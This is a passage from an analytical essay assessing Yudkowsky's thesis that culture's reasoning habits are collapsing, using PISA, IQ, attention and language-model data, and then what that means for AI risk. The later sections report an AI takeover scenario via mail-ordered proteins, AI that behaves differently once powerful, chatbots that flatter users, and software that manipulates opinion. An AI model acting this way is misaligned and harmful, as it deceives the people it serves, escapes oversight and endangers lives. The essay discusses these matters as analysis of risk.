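In April 2018, readers of *Local Validity* had already argued about whether Yudkowsky's claim was justified. One critic thought that Judge Pendarvis from *Little Fuzzy* and the Shkreli juror were no better evidence of a collapse than the single hot day that Yudkowsky rejects as proof of global warming. The judge might even be weaker evidence, because warming makes hot days more likely, but it isn't clear that a collapsing culture would produce fewer fictional judges like Pendarvis.

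To illustrate the critic's point, suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that the collapse has happened, and that a shortage of such judges is 1.2 times as likely if the collapse has happened as if it hasn't. Learning of the shortage should raise their estimate only to about 55%.

Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had argued against claims of collapse before and remained unconvinced. But he defended Yudkowsky because he thought people should be free to state conclusions they can't fully document. For example, someone who has known a friend for many years might be 40 to 1 sure of one of the friend's personality traits and still have no short argument that would persuade a stranger. He agreed that it might help if Yudkowsky marked such claims as undefended.

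The critic answered that it was fine to state a belief but not to give bad reasons for it. Another reader thought the novel was meant only to illustrate the claim. That is a fair defence of the passage, but it leaves the claim without support. The critic also warned that many small observations are often correlated, which makes them weaker evidence than they seem. This applies to Yudkowsky's observations, which all came through his own reading and social media feeds.

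### Reading, maths and adult skills

The largest recent measurements come from PISA, a test of 15-year-olds run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. About 760,000 students in 91 countries and economies took the 2025 test. The OECD (2026) found that average scores across its member countries had fallen since 2015 by 28 points in reading and 22 in maths. Students typically gain about 20 points in a year of school. Half of the fall in reading came after 2022. In *International launch of PISA 2025*, the OECD's secretary-general, Mathias Cormann (2026), called this the biggest drop between two rounds so far.

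The kinds of questions students got wrong are more relevant to Yudkowsky's argument than the average scores. According to the OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025*, success rates fell fastest on questions about long texts. Between 2018 and 2022, performance fell more on questions that required evaluating a text or combining several pieces of information than on questions that required finding a single fact. From 2018 to 2025, the declines were more even. The share of students who rushed through simple opening sentences and got them wrong rose from almost 7% in 2018 to 11% in 2025.

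This is roughly what one would expect if teenagers were losing the habit of following an argument. But students reported making less effort on the test, which has no consequences for them, so lower effort may explain part of the fall. Science scores, which depend partly on judging evidence, fell by only about 7 points over the decade and held steady after 2022.

The timing of the fall in PISA scores doesn't fit a decline that began before 1962. Reading scores peaked around 2012, and maths scores stayed close to their 2003 level until 2018. These dates fit smartphones and social media better than television or even the early web. However, PISA started only in 2000, so it can't show what happened earlier.

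Differences between countries also don't fit Yudkowsky's theory well. From 2015 to 2025, reading scores fell by about 60 points in Norway and the Netherlands but by only about 7 in the United States and Britain, and in Türkiye they rose by 34. English speakers have the largest pool of memes competing for their attention, so his theory might predict the worst results there. But Dutch and Norwegian teenagers read plenty of English online, and schools differ in many other ways. The pandemic doesn't explain the pattern well either. Reading scores fell by 21 points after 2022 in Sweden, which kept its schools open in the spring of 2020, but did not change significantly in Costa Rica, which closed its schools for about 20 weeks. The OECD thinks several causes worked together, including disrupted lessons, more absence and less reading for pleasure.

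Adults have done less badly. The OECD's *Adult skills in literacy and numeracy declining or stagnating* (2024) reports that about 160,000 people aged 16 to 65 in 31 countries took part in the latest survey of adult skills. The OECD's *How adults’ proficiency in key information-processing skills has changed* compares the 2023 results with those from 2011 to 2017 in the 27 countries and economies that took part both times. Literacy rose in 2, fell in 11 and didn't change significantly in 14. Numeracy rose in 8 and fell in 7. The comparison is imperfect because everyone used a tablet in 2023, while about a quarter of people answered on paper the first time.

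If people had generally become worse at thinking, numeracy would probably have fallen in more countries than it rose. The losses were also largest among people with little schooling. That doesn't rule out cultural damage, but they aren't obviously the people Yudkowsky had in mind when he complained about academics, editors and political activists.

Finland is the oddest case, because reading scores among its 15-year-olds fell by 55 points in a decade while adult literacy rose by 15 points on the adult survey's own scale. Even its 16- to 24-year-olds improved, as did young adults in Norway. Some of these young adults belonged to the age groups whose PISA scores were falling, so perhaps they caught up later, or hadn't tried very hard on the test at 15. The students who took PISA in 2025 were too young for the adult survey, so it can't show whether they will catch up as well.

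### Intelligence and attention

Intelligence tests go back much further than PISA. For most of the 20th century, average scores rose by about three points a decade in many countries, a trend known as the Flynn effect after James Flynn, who documented it. Scores rose while radio and television were spreading, the opposite of what the essay's title suggests.

Scores later began to fall in some rich countries. Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg studied the scores of Norwegian men tested for military service in *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused* (2018). Scores rose among men born between 1962 and the mid-1970s, then fell among those born up to 1991. The same rise and fall appeared between brothers, so it can't have come simply from some kinds of family having more children than others. Something in the men's surroundings changed, and the media are one possible cause.

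But the first men in the falling group took the test in the 1990s. That is early for the Internet to have done much harm, and more than 30 years too late for a collapse that had begun by 1962. Yudkowsky could reply that IQ tests measure how well people solve puzzles, not whether they listen to opponents. He could then keep the 1962 date, but his claim would be about intellectual manners, which is narrower than the claim about general intelligence in his title.

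The evidence on attention is even less clear. Many articles claim that people now have shorter attention spans than goldfish. American University's *The Myth of the Shrinking Attention Span* (2025) traces this claim to a 2015 report by a consumer research team at Microsoft Canada and finds no evidence for it. In *Have Attention Spans Been Declining?* (2023), niplav reviewed related research for LessWrong and found few direct studies. niplav estimated a 65% probability that attention spans had declined over the previous two decades, which readers often mistook for a 65% decline.

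People do switch tasks more often than they used to. In the mid-2000s, the psychologist Gloria Mark observed office workers spending about two and a half minutes on a screen task before switching. That fell to about 75 seconds in the 2010s and about 47 seconds in the early 2020s, according to Scientific American's *How to recover your shrinking attention span*. However, her counts include useful switches, such as opening another document, and they don't measure how long people could concentrate if they had to.

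Tests of concentration give different results. *Is there a Flynn effect for attention?* (Denise Andrzejewski and colleagues, 2024) combined about 30 years of results from a test in which people search rows of similar letters for the right ones. Adults improved, while children got worse in some respects. niplav hadn't expected the improvement and became slightly less worried. *Attention Spans Aren't Shrinking* quotes two attention researchers. Edward Vogel, a psychologist, has measured college students' attention for 20 years and found it remarkably stable, and Michael Posner sees no real evidence of change since the late 1800s. If Posner is right, a decline that began before 1962 had no measurable effect on people's basic ability to concentrate.

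### Political speeches

When a LessWrong user asked for evidence of memetic collapse, the main answer was that the reading level of the US president's annual State of the Union message to Congress had dropped a lot over time. Written sentences in general have also become shorter, with fewer nested clauses.

Unlike the other measures, sentence length began to decline before 1962. But sentences were already getting shorter before broadcasting existed, so broadcasting can't have started the decline. One commenter noted that the trend doesn't match the early 20th-century peak in scientific progress that Yudkowsky seemed to believe in. Another suggested that the average level might fall simply because more people had learned to read.

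Another problem with the State of the Union is that its format changed. From 1801 until 1912 presidents sent it to Congress in writing, and since 1913 they have usually delivered it as a speech, later broadcast on radio and television. Speakers use shorter sentences than writers do. Reading-level formulas mostly measure the length of words and sentences, so a president who explained a difficult policy clearly in short sentences would score lower than one who made a bad argument in long ones.

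### Experiments on people and language models

Unlike trends, experiments can show whether the Internet caused anything. Noah Castelo and colleagues (2025), in *Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention, mental health, and subjective well-being*, recruited 467 people to block the Internet on their phones for two weeks. Participants could still call, text and use a computer. The researchers randomly assigned half to start immediately and the rest two weeks later. During the block, people's scores on a test of sustained attention rose by about as much as ten years of ageing would lower them.

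Only about a quarter of the participants kept the block on for at least 10 of the 14 days, and everyone knew when it was on, so their expectations may have affected the results. Still, the trial is decent evidence that having the Internet on a phone makes it harder to concentrate. It is weak evidence for damaged cultural software, because the researchers didn't test how people respond to arguments. Two weeks is also very little time to relearn a way of thinking, so the improvement more likely came from removing a distraction.

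In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"!*, Shuo Xing and colleagues (2025) tested something closer to the essay's mechanism, but in language models. They further trained four existing models on Twitter posts. In one comparison, some models got short, very popular posts and others got the same amount of text from longer, less popular ones. As the share of popular posts rose from none to all, one model's score fell from 74.9 to 57.2 on a test of scientific reasoning and from 84.4 to 52.3 on a task that involved a long text. The models had started to skip steps in their reasoning. Further training on better text only partly reversed the decline.

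The posts' popularity predicted the damage better than their length did, as Yudkowsky would expect. The experiment shows that text that wins the competition for attention can be bad material for a system that learns by imitating it. Yudkowsky thinks people also learn to reason partly by imitation, so the result makes his mechanism somewhat more plausible.

But the experiment can't show whether the effect occurs in people, or how large it is. The extra training adjusted the models to predict whatever posts the researchers chose, whereas people forget most of what they scroll past and have teachers, jobs and friends who object when they talk nonsense. Many people can also joke in the style of Twitter and still write a careful report. A direct test would randomly assign teenagers different things to read for a year, then see how they respond to polite disagreement.

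## What would it mean for society's ability to handle advanced AI?

*Is Clickbait Destroying Our General Intelligence?* draws no conclusion about the dangers of AI. Its one remark about AI concerns how hard it would be to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can reason about as broadly as a person. Yudkowsky thought reproducing humanity's cultural software would be a small part of the work, because he considered it shallow. *Local Validity as a Key to Sanity and Civilization* comes slightly closer when Yudkowsky doubts, in passing, that the United States will fall into anarchy "before the AGI timeline runs out", which suggests he expected AGI to come first. It was mostly other people who connected memetic collapse to AI risk.

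### Which habits would people need?

Nobody has seen a machine that far surpasses people at everything, so much of the case for or against fearing one consists of unfamiliar arguments. *Local Validity* discusses one such argument, that AI can't rapidly improve itself because of the "no free lunch" theorem. The theorem shows that no learning method beats all others when averaged over every possible problem. Yudkowsky thinks this argument is terrible, and that even people who agree with its conclusion should say so. The real world contains only some of the possible problems, and people already learn about it much better than chance. Someone who welcomes any argument for their own side wouldn't notice the mistake.

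People also have to decide which experts to trust, because AI researchers disagree about the danger and many of those who know the most work for companies that sell the technology.

Bargaining over AI would also be harder, because a company or country that slows down alone may fall behind. *Local Validity* models such situations as a game in which two sides who cheat each other get 2 each and two who cooperate get 3 each. Someone who cheats a cooperator gets 5 and leaves the other with 0. If each side gives up 0.1 for enforcement, both can count on 2.9. But if the rules bind only one side, that side ends up with −0.1. Accepting the deal therefore beats the 2 a side would get without one only if it is more than 70% sure that the rules will bind its rival too. People who think of fairness as a favour for friends will seldom be that sure, so they will turn down deals that would have helped everyone.

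Inspections can partly replace trust. The United States and the Soviet Union trusted each other very little in 1987, but they agreed to destroy a whole class of missiles and let inspectors check. An agreement on AI could work similarly if inspectors could monitor the computer chips.

Damage to these habits might be unusually hard to repair, because a society that has lost some of its ability to reason would have to use what remains to recover the rest. The commenter who credited the fall in smoking to a society that could still reason about the problem doubted that the United States could repair damage to that ability.

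The logic is sound, but the example fits badly with Yudkowsky's dates. He thinks the collapse had begun by 1962, and the US Surgeon General's first report on smoking came out in 1964. About 42% of American adults smoked in 1965, compared with about 12% in the early 2020s, so this major success in public reasoning came during the supposed decline. AI may be a harder case, though, because anti-smoking campaigners could point to people who had already died from smoking.

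### The pandemic as a test run

*Coronavirus as a test-run for X-risks*, a LessWrong post from June 2020, applied Yudkowsky's essay to existential risks, those that could kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's future. It argued that governments had planned for the pandemic as badly as pessimists expected, but that governments and individuals then reacted much more strongly than expected. On 1 March 2020, Wei Dai, a well-known LessWrong writer, had predicted between 190 and 760 million deaths. By June, forecasters at Good Judgment gave only a 1% chance of more than 80 million deaths. Behavioural scientists advising the British government had been nearly certain that the public wouldn't obey a strict lockdown, but most people did.

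The post called this reaction "Morituri Nolumus Mori", Latin for "we who are about to die don't want to". When cases rise, people get frightened and stay at home, and when cases fall, they go out again. This may explain why, in places without much of a plan, each infected person tended to infect about one other. In many countries, people began staying at home before their governments told them to.

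The post brings in Yudkowsky because people's reaction to a danger depends on how well they perceive it. If clickbait has made people worse at understanding a shared external world, they may not notice how much danger they are in and will react less strongly. The post suggests that countries with high social trust should therefore do better, and gives Japan, Denmark and Sweden as examples. Sweden is an awkward choice, because by that June its COVID-19 death rate was several times Denmark's.

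The post also described how a similar reaction to AI might unfold. Over a couple of years the warning signs slowly get worse, a few safety researchers raise the alarm, and most people ignore them despite some smaller disasters. Then, for no obvious reason, everyone panics and governments ban AI development, either just in time or slightly too late. Whether the ban comes in time depends on how fast the threat grows. By the post's estimate, the late response to the coronavirus would have worked perfectly if each infected person had initially infected only 1.5 to 2 others, but would have been hopeless if each had infected 8.

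Readers pointed out that staying at home protects the person who does it, so people had a selfish reason to act, whereas a company that stops building AI loses business to its rivals. Another reader thought a late ban would last only a few years, because better algorithms would let people build the same system with less hardware.

There may also be nothing for the public to react to. *AGI ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022) describes an AI that emails DNA sequences to a laboratory, gets proteins back by post and persuades someone who doesn't know who is asking to mix them. The result kills everyone. If AI takes over like this, even a public with excellent habits of thought would have to act on arguments alone, because it would see no warning comparable to rising case numbers in an epidemic.

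*Relevant pre-AGI possibilities* (Kokotajlo, 2020) lists changes that might happen before AGI and affect how well it goes. One is that society could get worse at noticing problems, discussing them and finding the truth. Possible causes include propaganda, filter bubbles, and competition between memes that makes ideas more catchy but less true or important. The last of these is nearly Yudkowsky's mechanism, but Kokotajlo's footnote cites a different LessWrong post, about Goodhart's law. A commenter brought up Yudkowsky's essay and thought that danger makes a society somewhat smarter, unless it already thinks too poorly to recognize the danger.

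Kokotajlo expected such a decline to make it harder for people, including those trying to make AI safe, to work out how to influence its development. But he called the list that included this possibility a speculative brainstorm, and he spent only a few seconds on the probability of each item. The list shows that a careful forecaster took the possibility seriously, but it adds no evidence that the decline is happening.

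### What does Yudkowsky blame now?

On April Fools' Day 2022, Yudkowsky announced that his institute's new strategy was "death with dignity", though his later writing leaves little doubt that the pessimism was sincere. Lawfare quotes him as saying that humanity wasn't going to solve the alignment problem (getting an AI's goals to match what people want), "or even try very hard". It adds that his pessimism has stayed much the same since.

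*AGI ruin*, which Yudkowsky published two months later, gives 43 reasons for this pessimism, most of them technical. For example, engineers normally learn from failures, but if the first sufficiently powerful AI has the wrong goals, nobody will be left to learn from the failure. Training an AI where mistakes are harmless may not work either, because it could behave differently once it has the power to do harm. He doesn't think the problem is impossible in principle, and guesses that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, people could build a safe superintelligence in about six months.

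His next explanation is competition. *AGI ruin* argues that the leading developer can't save the world just by deciding not to build AGI, because powerful chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms. Yudkowsky expects that within about two years, five others could build something equally dangerous. This is the kind of trap he described in *Inadequate Equilibria*, and even fairly sensible people can get caught in it.

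Yudkowsky considers a possible remedy for bad public thinking, in which someone releases GPT-4 on Twitter to give everyone scientifically literate arguments. He thinks this would be nice, but that some other laboratory would still destroy the world a few months later.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of his institute, again put the difficulty of the problem first. They compare AI research to alchemy, in which people got interesting results without understanding why. They also blame the race between developers and the reluctance of worried people to sound alarmist. That reluctance is a cultural problem, but nearly the opposite of clickbait, which rewards people for sounding alarmed. Memetic collapse is not important to either work's argument.

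However, the book's proposed solution makes the older essay more relevant. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international agreement to stop building more powerful AI. That would require voters and officials in rival countries to accept an unfamiliar argument before any disaster proved it right, then trust one another enough to make a deal. The quality of public reasoning would matter much less if a small team could solve alignment. Yudkowsky and Soares find some hope in humanity's success so far in avoiding nuclear war, most of which also came after 1962.

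### How has society responded so far?

One reader of Yudkowsky's essay noticed that ideas about AI risk had done fairly well in the 2010s, when the Internet was supposedly ruining people's judgement, but conceded that these ideas might just have needed time to spread.

They have since spread much further. An October 2026 report from the polling centre AP-NORC is titled *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major proposals in Congress that would each let the government block dangerous models.

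None of these bills is law, and only one Republican has backed the strictest one. In September 2026, AI companies signed voluntary commitments with President Trump. Reuters reported in December that six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

Public concern about AI and failure to pass laws on it can each result from good or bad reasoning. Someone may worry about AI because they followed a careful argument or because they saw frightening headlines, which get more clicks, as they did on Upworthy. A senator who doesn't support a bill might understand the arguments and think it would do more harm than good, or might be responding sensibly to donors and party leaders, as *Inadequate Equilibria* would predict.

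The larger problem is that Yudkowsky's claim implies Americans are handling AI worse than they would have in, say, 1955, which nobody can test directly. History provides only rough comparisons, and they point in different directions. In 1974 biologists called for a pause in some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and the US government issued safety guidelines two years later. Public health experts warned about leaded petrol in the 1920s, but the United States didn't start phasing it out until the 1970s. Four years without a federal AI law since ChatGPT came out looks slow compared with the DNA guidelines but quick compared with the response to leaded petrol. Most of the delay over petrol also came before the supposed collapse.

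A fairer test would take a long list of technologies that experts had warned about and compare how long governments took to act in each decade, allowing for how clear the evidence was and how much money was at stake. That would measure only speed. To find out whether people reason worse than they used to, researchers could apply the test suggested for newspaper letters to the congressional hearings on DNA research in the 1970s and those on AI.

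### Do chatbots reward better ideas?

AI may itself change which ideas spread. Yudkowsky complained that people find it less pleasant to defer to experts than to hear that their intuitions are right. A chatbot can give each user that reassurance, whatever they believe.

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues tested 11 AI models and found that they endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did, even when the users described deceiving or manipulating someone. The researchers then ran two experiments with 1,604 people in total. In one, participants discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot that either flattered them or didn't. Those who got flattery became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the answers as better, trusted the chatbot more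 and were more willing to use it again.

The experiments closely match the essay's mechanism, because the answers that made people less fair were also the ones that would attract users. But they measured people's attitudes soon after the conversation, so they don't show that anyone lost a habit. They were also about personal quarrels, and people may react differently when a chatbot flatters their opinions about economics.

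Chatbots can also correct people. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello and colleagues asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. Each person then had a three-round conversation with GPT-4 Turbo, which either answered that evidence or, in the control group, discussed something unrelated. Answering the evidence reduced belief in the theory by about 20% on average, for example from 80 to 64 on a 100-point scale, and the effect was just as large two months later. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the chatbot's claims and found one misleading and none false.

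This is quite strong evidence against the most pessimistic reading of Yudkowsky's essay. Believers in conspiracy theories are supposed to be especially hard to persuade, yet many changed their minds when something patiently answered their actual reasons. If they had lost the ability to respond to arguments, this shouldn't have worked.

However, the researchers had told the chatbot to correct people, and its users had agreed to take part in a study. Outside the laboratory, someone who dislikes being corrected can switch to a more agreeable chatbot, so companies competing for users have a reason to flatter them. That reason is weaker where mistakes are obvious. A programmer will soon abandon a chatbot that praises code that doesn't run, but mistakes in political opinions are rarely so easy to see. The skill that lets a chatbot correct people could also be used to mislead them. Kokotajlo's list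 includes software that learns how people respond and steers their opinions regardless of the evidence, which governments could use to control their populations.

Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists getting AI to improve society's collective thinking, rather than distort it, among the major challenges ahead. It warns that AI could speed up change so much that institutions have no time for long deliberation or slow trial and error. Yudkowsky's remark that cultural software can be redeveloped fairly quickly is less comforting on that timescale. If people learn these habits of thought mainly while growing up, children who start learning better ones in 2027 won't be adults until about 2045. Chatbots could reach adults sooner, but Costello and colleagues showed only that a conversation can change a belief. They didn't test whether people got better at judging later arguments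 on their own.
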